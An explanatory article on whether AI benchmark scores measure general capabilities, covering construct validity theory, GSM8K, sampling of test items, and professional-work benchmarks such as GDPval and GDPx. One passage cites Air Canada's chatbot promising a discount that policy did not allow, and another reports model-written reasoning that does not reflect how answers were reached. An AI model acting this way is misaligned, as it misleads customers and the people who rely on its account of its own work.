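# Do AI benchmarks measure general capability? Construct validity, realistic tests and the evaluation of each new model

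## What a benchmark score is taken to show

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer runs a model through the tasks, counts the successes and publishes the score, usually next to those of rival models. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text. Benchmark scores guide research spending and appear in advertising. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

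Most people use benchmark scores to judge whether a model can reason, write software or do a professional's work. Nobody can observe these capabilities directly, so people infer them from performance. Psychologists call such an ability a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the usual example, in which a model does well on a mathematics benchmark and people credit it with a general ability to reason mathematically. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports such an inference.

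### GSM8K as an example

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability, and that a research community has adopted as a common basis for comparing methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition for language models. It describes a benchmark as a task (what the model has to do) and a metric (the rule that turns its answers into a number), which together represent a phenomenon (the ability of interest).

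Their example is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 1,000 of the problems are for testing and the rest are for training. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for six people, some of whom drink more than others, and the model has to work out how many cans are left (eleven). The phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a response as correct only if its final answer matches the stored one. The individual questions are called items.

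Exact match is easy to compute and requires no judgement from a grader, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues used the same final-answer rule to label solutions for training, and acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. They also found that a fairly small model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

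A score of 90% on GSM8K shows only that one model, under one set of conditions, produced the expected number for 90% of the problems. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems are difficult partly because they require reading comprehension, and the score does not separate that skill from reasoning.

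### From the score to the claim

A claim about a model's usefulness based on its benchmark score depends on three inferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a longer series of inferences and attaches conditions to each one.

The observed score is the average of the item scores, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The expected score is the average the model would get over the whole population of such items, most of which nobody has written. The expected score can be safely inferred from the observed one if the items played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from the same population, and are numerous enough. If a model answers 90 of 100 items correctly, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. At the same accuracy on 1,000 items, it is about two.

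*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from which questions were selected for the test. Developers who report a single percentage often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

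The next inference is from the expected score to the capability. Statistics help less here, because someone has to argue that the task captures what the capability consists of, that the items represent its range, and that the scoring rule rewards success at it. Salaudeen and colleagues show that stronger claims need more support. A model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, can probably also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model has human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

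The last inference is that a model with the capability will also perform well in work outside the test, where the materials are messier and mistakes affect people.

An invented example shows how one of these inferences can hold while another fails. A firm writes 100 bookkeeping questions, each describing a transaction and asking which account it belongs to. A model gets 90 right, and the firm announces that the model understands bookkeeping and can keep a small shop's books.

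Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions and their answers were on a public website and ended up in the model's training data. The model gets all 60 right and 30 of the other 40, for a score of 90. On new questions of the same sort it would score about 75. The score of 90 therefore overstates how well the model does bookkeeping, even if the questions are a good measure of bookkeeping and bookkeeping is what the shop needs.

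Even without the leak, the model could score 90 on a thousand fresh questions without understanding bookkeeping. If the question writers nearly always included the name of the right account in the description, a model could succeed by copying that word. The score would be accurate, and would be just as accurate next year. A model that understood bookkeeping might well cope with the shop, but a score that can be earned by copying words is no reason to think this model understands it.

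Suppose instead that the writers avoided that habit, and the model can classify each transaction correctly however it is worded. The shop's records still arrive as a box of receipts. Some are unreadable, one supplier has billed twice, and only the owner can explain a missing payment. The model enters the duplicate bill and never asks about the payment. It has the capability the firm named, but the job also required others.

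The testing theorist Michael Kane compared such inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can bring down the conclusion even if the others are sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow this comparison and advise looking for the weakest inference. If one fails, the score may still support a narrower claim that depends on fewer inferences. The firm with the leaked questions, for example, could still report a score of 75 on the 40 unleaked ones, with a wide margin of error.

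### Reliability, kinds of validity evidence, and correlation

Reliability is how consistent a score would be if someone repeated the test with other runs of the model or with equivalent items. A highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, as the bookkeeping test with the copying habit does.

The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Salaudeen and colleagues follow, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a benchmark's scores rather than to the benchmark itself. GSM8K scores may be valid evidence that a model solves school word problems but not that it reasons like an adult. Psychologists and philosophers have competing theories of what ultimately makes such an interpretation correct, and *Establishing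 Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends one of them for language models. There is less disagreement about which kinds of evidence to collect.

| Kind of evidence | Question | What someone might do for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the test look like a test of the capability? | Ask mathematics teachers to read a sample of the problems |
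| Content coverage | Do the items represent the whole range of tasks that the capability includes? | Compare the problems with a school syllabus and list the gaps |
| Item realism (also "ecological validity") | How closely do the items resemble the task as it occurs outside the test? | Compare the problems with sums that people bring to a chatbot |
| Convergent evidence | Do scores agree with other tests of the same capability? | Run the same models on another set of school problems |
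| Discriminant evidence | Do scores agree less with tests of different capabilities? | Run the same models on a vocabulary test |
| Predictive validity | Do scores forecast results outside the benchmark? | Check whether higher-scoring models later mark homework more accurately |

Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. Researchers who prize Olympiad problems, for instance, may neglect other kinds of reasoning.

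Several of these checks rely on the correlation coefficient, usually written *r*, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. The calculation multiplies each model's distance from the average on test A by its distance from the average on test B, counting distances below the average as negative. It then adds up the products over all models and divides the sum by the largest total that scores with those spreads could have produced. The result is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. If five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on test A and 20, 30, 25, 45 and 40 on test B, *r* is 0.84. With so few models, adding a sixth could change that figure a good deal.

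Every model in this example scored at least 30 points lower on test B, so scores on two tests can be highly correlated even when they are much lower on one of them. The same thing happens with real benchmarks. ImageNet tests whether a program can name what a photograph shows. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues created a new set of test images in 2019 by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more securely than claims about how often a model will be right.

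### Where the concern came from

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Nobody can observe intelligence or extroversion directly, so a psychologist who builds a test of either has to argue that it measures the trait. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 paper "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" is the classic account of how to make that argument.

Early machine learning benchmarks were used to support only small claims. From the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work on the same well-specified problem with the same public data, and a referee scores their systems on unseen data. In a speech transcription contest, for example, the score measures roughly what the sponsor wants to know, which is how well each system transcribes speech.

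Claims about benchmarks then became broader than the tasks in them. Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks that researchers had come to treat as measures of general ability: ImageNet for vision, and GLUE, a bundle of English-language tasks, for "general language understanding". They compared both to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that is said to hold everything in the whole wide world but has arbitrary rooms, such as one for carrots. GLUE's designers had collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Companies nevertheless used such scores in their advertising. In January 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general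 AI".

Raji and colleagues concluded that no fixed dataset can measure a general capability and that adding more tasks will not help. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits and error analysis. Their position paper's conclusion is stronger than its two cases, GLUE and ImageNet, can support. Every test is finite, but a finite sample can support a conclusion about a large population if the population is defined and carefully sampled. The more damaging finding is that the benchmarks' developers had not done this for "language understanding" or "vision", so nobody could say what population the scores represented.

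### How often benchmark authors make the case

Bean and colleagues tried to find out how common the problem is. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, then screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522. On a check sample of 50 papers, it kept ten, two of them wrongly, and wrongly dropped one. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 papers, accepted 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

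The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles define the phenomenon they set out to measure, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. They found some evidence for the benchmark's validity in 53.4% of the articles. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is real or due to chance.

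For most papers, these figures rest on the answers of a single reviewer. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on 68.1% of answers across all questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.524, which is moderate. On whether a paper defines its phenomenon, however, they agreed in only 53.7% of cases. Two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree half the time, so kappa was just 0.073. It was somewhat higher, at 0.305, for the question about validity evidence. The 78.2% figure for definitions is therefore uncertain. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, their popular account of the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues write that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, which is consistent with the 78.2% only if "clear" also excludes contested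 definitions. The review lists no agreement figure for the statistics question. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable because an error bar is easier to spot than a definition of reasoning, but that is a guess.

The review counts the validity evidence that papers report, so a paper that reports none may still contain a good benchmark. The review's corpus ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for the tests companies now cite when announcing new models. But little suggests that the problem has gone away. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

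## Stating the capability and the claim

Before writing any questions, a benchmark builder has to decide what the benchmark should measure and what people may conclude from a score. "Reasoning" and "understanding" each have several meanings, and a builder who doesn't choose one can't tell whether a question belongs in the test. Psychologists have three main accounts of what it takes for a test to measure such a capability, and the builder's work depends on which account they follow.

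### Three accounts of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss traits such as anxiety, where no single outcome can settle whether a test is right. They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs nothing more. If she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, she has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If X does measure anxiety, scores should rise with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example) and with scores on an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They should have little to do with social class or career aims, which ambition would probably affect.

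Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of predicted relations a nomological network. Some of the relations link constructs to one another, and at least some must link constructs to things people can observe. The network gives the construct its meaning. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Anyone who proposes a test therefore has to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it.

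The network can also put rough limits on how much of the variation in test scores reflects the construct. The square of the correlation between two sets of scores is the share of variation they have in common. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the variation in the creativity test's scores, leaving random noise aside, is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively put the share due to creativity between 36% and 84%.

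Later theorists paid more attention to what people conclude from scores. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may leave out part of the capability (construct underrepresentation), or something other than that capability may affect the scores (construct-irrelevant variance), as when long texts in a history exam lower the marks of poor readers. Messick also counts the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether to use it for a given purpose.

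Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, keeps both concerns but separates them. A use needs justification beyond the evidence for an interpretation, and a bad use doesn't necessarily discredit the interpretation. A builder who follows Kane writes out each inference from the score to the conclusion, lists its assumptions and checks them, but doesn't need every kind of evidence for every claim.

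Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. On this account, a researcher should study how the attribute produces the scores, and correlations with other attributes are irrelevant. The builder of a reasoning benchmark would have to show that models have reasoning ability and that it produces their answers.

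### Which account suits benchmarks

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that benchmark builders should follow Cronbach and Meehl. He thinks the causal account requires too much. Researchers who study how language models work internally have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but none that clearly corresponds to reasoning. He objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but give little help with what reasoning is.

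He proposes that the builder draw up the network before writing any tests. For reasoning, he draws on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human abilities, in which reasoning includes narrower tasks such as continuing a number series, solving syllogisms and planning. The builder writes a benchmark for each task and combines the scores in a weighted average. The builder then checks whether models' scores fit the theory's predictions that reasoning is positively related to working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and unrelated to emotional intelligence.

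If a prediction fails, the benchmark may be bad or the theory may be wrong, and there is no formula for telling which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is reasonable, but a builder could use it to justify repairing the benchmark until its results match the theory. Cronbach and Meehl limit such repairs by holding that nobody can maintain that a test reflects a construct after repeated negative results.

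Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka had already argued for Kane's approach in 2025. They recommend four steps: define the inference, state the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The two papers still share some ground, because Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that a claim about something as abstract as reasoning needs a theory of it, and they mention nomological networks as one way to supply it.

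Kane's approach and the 2026 procedure differ on where to begin. On Kane's approach, someone who only wants to claim that a model can solve school word problems can skip the network of abilities and concentrate on sampling the problems well. Under the 2026 procedure, a builder starts with the network, and a claim about a capability then needs a family of benchmarks. In psychology, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against such networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben replies that running another benchmark on the same model is easy, while getting the same people to sit many tests is hard. But someone still has to write good benchmarks. For most builders, it seems more practical to follow Kane's order and add a network when the claim names a broad capability.

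### What "reasoning" can mean

A company that says a model can reason might mean that the model gives correct answers to problems people solve by reasoning, that it works through those problems soundly, or that it can solve problems unlike any in its training data.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning from two easier ways of getting an answer right. One is memorisation, which it defines as near-exact recall of text the model has seen. One of its examples, a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has read the definition of "appeal to ignorance" can retrieve the name, which even a person couldn't work out without having seen it.

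They use "comprehension" unusually narrowly, to mean learned associations that survive rewording. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right one.

They define reasoning as a search for a connection through intermediate ideas. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the flaw in an argument. The argument is that a special education programme would help all children because it helped the children aged three to five in a study. The correct option is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children who had already received other schooling, and finding it requires checking each option against the argument.

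They also state the definition formally. Starting from a problem *x*, the system produces a first state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on. It chooses each operation *f* based on the previous state, and stops at the first state that passes a test for reaching the goal. Both the choice of steps and their number have to depend on the problem, so a fixed sequence of five operations doesn't qualify.

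This definition matters because most language models are transformers, which put each piece of text through a fixed number of layers and so can't carry out a search of unlimited length in one pass. A model can get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should examine the written steps as well as the answer. But the limit applies to searches that grow with the problem, so a model might still work through a short problem without writing down the steps.

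If "reasoning" means correct answers, the builder needs a representative set of problems and an accurate answer key. If it means a sound process, Nwadike and colleagues ask for two further checks on the model's steps. The steps have to be valid, meaning correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A program can often test this by redoing the arithmetic or checking a formal proof. The steps also have to be faithful, meaning they reflect what the model relied on. A researcher can test this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

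Faithfulness is the harder of the two to establish. In experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023), answers could stay the same after researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. Nwadike and colleagues cite these experiments and respond that researchers should measure faithfulness and train models to improve it. That is reasonable, but until someone has measured a particular model's faithfulness, even tidy written reasoning is weak evidence of how that model reached its answer.

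If "reasoning" means success on unfamiliar problems, the builder also has to consider what the model has already seen. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st by following a familiar pattern. The same question can therefore test reasoning in one model and comprehension in another. This weakens their own remark that a model can't answer the question about the education programme through memorisation and association, because a model that had seen that question in training could recall the answer.

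### The case for judging by results

Many people who use tests aren't interested in the process. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who cares that the score on a block test predicts something useful, not whether a worker can manipulate blocks. They also quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome used to check it.

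Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, apply similar thinking to language models. A developer who builds a product on a model needs to know whether the model can do the product's task, whatever its abstract capabilities. Saxon and colleagues cite Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable after its customer service chatbot promised a bereavement discount that the airline's policy didn't allow. One could call this a failure of rule-following or common sense, but they doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted it. They suggest that the developer of such a chatbot test it against the company's rules, using simulated customers who try to talk it into breaking them.

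This is convincing for a narrow job. If the test cases represent the work and the model handles them, a theory of reasoning adds little. It is less convincing when someone wants to use the model for work that the test didn't include. Saxon and colleagues note that a good student and an answer key both score 100% on an exam, but the answer key will be no use for the next one. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counsellors, who have to predict how people will behave in situations for which nobody has checked the test. A claim that a model can reason is nearly always a claim about such situations, so it needs evidence that success on the test will carry over to them. Sound working can be part of that evidence, and it also matters in itself if a student will learn from it.

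### Giving human tests to models

Someone who writes a test for people can assume that few of them have seen the questions and that all of them can do a little working in their heads. These assumptions may fail for a language model, and its score can then overstate or understate its capability.

A test can be easier for some people for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, and his example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know. Language models train on so much text that many of them may have been trained on items from standard intelligence tests. In one well-known puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. Asked when it covered half the lake, many people say day 24, and it takes some insight to see that the answer is day 47. The puzzle and its solution are on many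 websites, so a model can answer correctly, even with the numbers changed, by following a pattern that appeared many times in its training data.

The opposite error is construct-irrelevant difficulty, where something irrelevant to the capability makes a test too hard. A rule against written working is one example. A pupil can still do the steps mentally, but a model loses much of its means of solving the problem, as happened to the small model that Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K. Models can also produce a fact in one direction only, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model may name someone's mother correctly and then fail to name that woman's child. If a person failed the second question, an examiner would normally conclude that the person didn't know the two were related, but that conclusion would be wrong for the model.

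Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick notes that a heavy reading load distorts a test of subject knowledge, but belongs in a test used to predict success at a job that needs both reading and knowledge. Similarly, barring a model from writing out its working is fair if the product must answer instantly.

Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with critics who say that researchers shouldn't simply give human tests to models. In 2026, Freiesleben still started from a theory of human abilities, because people who hear that a model can reason will understand the word as they would for a person, and the technical definition should stay close to that meaning. But people will also assume that the model has the other abilities that accompany reasoning in humans. He cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, so this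 assumption would mislead them.

### A claim rewritten

Suppose a company announces that "model M can do multi-step mathematical reasoning" because M scored 95% on GSM8K. The announcement doesn't specify which problems the claim covers, what "reasoning" means or what result would disprove it. A version that others could check might look like this.

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | M correctly solves at least 90% of school word problems, and at least 90% of its correct answers come with sound written working |
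| Scope | Problems in English with one numerical answer, needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, which teachers wrote after M's training ended |
| Exclusions | Algebra, proofs, diagrams, problems with missing information, unfamiliar kinds of problem, and M's usefulness as a tutor |
| Conditions | A named version of M, a fixed prompt, written steps allowed, no calculator, code or web search, one attempt per problem |
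| Refuting result | M solves 87% or fewer of 500 new problems with two to four steps, or of 500 with five to eight; or teachers find sound working in 85% or fewer of 200 correct answers chosen at random |

At those scores the whole 95% margin of error lies below 90%. To support the claim, M would need about 93% on each set of 500 problems. A score between 87% and 93% would be inconclusive, and the company would have to test M on more problems.

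The short and long problems need separate scores because small errors accumulate over many steps, and an average over mostly short problems would hide this. If M gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve about 90% of two-step problems (0.95²) but only 66% of eight-step ones (0.95⁸).

The rewritten claim covers new problems of a familiar kind, since M has probably trained on thousands of similar ones. M might pass by what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension alone. The claim also leaves open whether M's written steps produced its answers. To claim that they did, the company would have to change a number in M's working, let M continue from there and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Someone would also have to read the continuations, because M might correct the changed number and keep its original answer, which would not show that it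 ignored the steps.

If M then solves 95% of the short problems and 80% of the long ones, the company can keep the claim for problems of two to four steps and drop the rest. If it suspects that the answer key is wrong for some of the long problems, it should check. But it needs to decide before the test what counts as a faulty problem, and apply the same rule to the problems M got right. Otherwise it could find a reason to discard every problem M got wrong.

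## Choosing test items and making them realistic

After writing down a claim, a benchmark's builder has to choose the test items. Nearly every capability covers more tasks than anyone could write out, so the builder needs a description of the whole range of tasks (the task space) and a rule for picking items from it. The builder also has to decide how closely each item should resemble the task as people do it at work.

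### Mapping and sampling the task space

The bookkeeping firm from the earlier example could begin by listing how bookkeeping jobs differ. Suppose it lists four kinds of transaction, three conditions the records may be in, and whether any information is missing, which makes 24 combinations. Some will hardly ever occur, and the firm can leave them out if it reports that it did. It then needs to know how common the others are, which it could find out by going through a year's records from a few dozen shops.

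In random sampling, every job in those records has the same chance of becoming an item. The model's score is then a fair estimate of how it would do on all of them, but the sample will include few rare jobs. Suppose 90% of jobs are routine and 10% irregular, and the model can do 95% of the routine ones and 40% of the irregular ones. A random sample of 100 jobs will include about ten irregular ones. The model will score about 89.5% overall, but its score on the irregular jobs will have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, so the firm will learn very little about the jobs the model is most likely to get wrong.

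Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the jobs into groups and drawing at random within each. With 50 routine and 50 irregular jobs, the margin on the irregular ones falls to about 14 points. The plain average would now be 67.5%, because irregular jobs make up half the items but only a tenth of the work. The firm corrects this by weighting each group's result by its share of the work (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40), which gives 89.5% again. The margin on the overall figure is still about six points, so in this case the firm can measure irregular jobs more precisely without making the overall estimate less precise.

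In targeted sampling, the builder picks items from certain parts of the map. The firm might collect double billings because it expects the model to miss them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score can't show how often the model would fail in ordinary work. Convenience sampling means using whatever is at hand, such as an existing exam.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, while another 27.0% combined it with other methods. More than half (55.2%) used targeted sampling at least in part, and only 17.1% drew any items at random. Many (42.6%) reused data from earlier benchmarks.

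Their example of what can go wrong is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Pupils sit it without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that reuses the problems has the same easy numbers, so a high score won't predict how a model performs on larger ones.

Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and argue that a small set of well-chosen items can support a claim better than a large, carelessly chosen one. This advice is practical for bookkeeping, because test items can be sampled from records of real jobs. No such record covers all reasoning problems, so someone building a reasoning test has to use a theory or expert judgement to decide which kinds of problem belong in it. Deliberately including items of each kind may then be the best available method.

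### The parts of item realism

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question asked in ordinary language. Constructed tasks were used in 40.7% of the benchmarks. In one, models read fictional conversations and answered questions about what the speakers believed. Other benchmarks combined real and constructed elements. For one of these, researchers collected shopping tasks from real people and had models carry them out on a mock website.

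Such mixtures are possible because realism has several parts, and a builder can vary each one separately. For bookkeeping they might look like this.

| Part | An item that is easy to write and mark | An item closer to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the task | A question writer invents a transaction | A shop's own transaction, with the names changed |
| Context | The prompt contains every relevant fact | The facts are somewhere in 300 files |
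| Length | One entry | A month's accounts |
| Tools | None | A spreadsheet, an accounting program and email |
| Interaction | Nobody to ask | An owner who answers some questions and forgets others |
| Ambiguity | "Which account does this belong to?" | "Can you sort out March?" |
| Standard of success | The answer matches a key | An accountant would sign the accounts unchanged |

The standard of success is easy to overlook because the model doesn't see it. *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists benchmarks with very different standards. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office workflows, checks whether the databases end up in the right state. FrontierCode, a programming test, is graded on whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a document that meets every listed criterion still gets no credit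 if it contains a serious fabrication. A law firm would probably agree with that rule, but the rule will produce lower scores than an average over the criteria.

Testing interaction requires a separate kind of benchmark. In τ²-Bench Telecom, on the same list, a model plays a support agent helping a simulated customer. Each controls part of the equipment, so they have to coordinate, and a model that identifies the right fix can still fail if it explains it badly.

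Ambiguity in test items can matter just as much. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's summary of mostly negative user feedback, so it is weak evidence about the model. But if it is right, a benchmark that spells out every requirement would miss the fault that bothers users most.

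### Four benchmarks of professional work

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval. The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (2025), describes 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI has published 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from real work products. In one task, the model acts as a police firearms training coordinator and has to write a report for the chief of police on buying new rifles.

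Other experts then compare the model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's as better, as good or worse (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*). According to the blogger amaarora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, the best result at release was 47.6%, counting ties as well as wins, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. OpenAI now uses an internal second version of GDPval in its charts for GPT-6.2, so newer scores may not be comparable with the original ones.

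The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include video editing, architecture, product design and game development, and the median project took a person about 11 hours. Each AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

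Both of these benchmarks give the model the relevant material at the start, but Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes one in which the model has to find it. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote four fictional projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy, with 91 tasks between them. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another.

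Graders check each AA-Briefcase deliverable against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's deliverable. At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on the rubric, but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The AA-Briefcase leaderboard combines the three kinds of grading into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. As of early November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1813 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1800. Each rating has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. An Elo rating also shows only how models compare with one another, so a reader needs the rubric results to tell whether the top model does the job well or is just the best of several poor ones.

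The newest of the four is *GDPx*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. GDPx therefore covers 11 domains, including chip design, law, biology and AI research, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist companies supplied its 206 tasks. Under30CEO describes the finance tasks, in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the model has to find the facts it needs in some 2,000 files.

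The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. The 12% is an average over three attempts, with equal weight for each domain. These scores are not shares of tasks completed, because some domains are graded pass or fail and others on a continuous scale (menow.fr, *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November, though they call it bad at software engineering.

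| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 91 | 206 |
| Source | Professionals' own work products | Completed freelance projects | Fictional projects that industry experts wrote | Tasks from 14 specialist companies |
| Context | Supplied | Supplied | Spread over hundreds of files per task | Spread over thousands of files in finance |
| Success | An expert rates the output as good as a professional's, or better | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's | It meets every criterion in the rubric | Varies by domain |
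| Leading model at launch | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 3% (June 2026) | 12% (November 2026) |

### How far the level depends on these choices

The last row can't show whether models improved, because each benchmark tested different models on different work. The closest comparison is between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which appeared about a month apart and both used real work to compare a model's output with a professional's. Transformer puts OpenAI's models at roughly 35% on GDPval at the time, up from about 10% a year earlier, while GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

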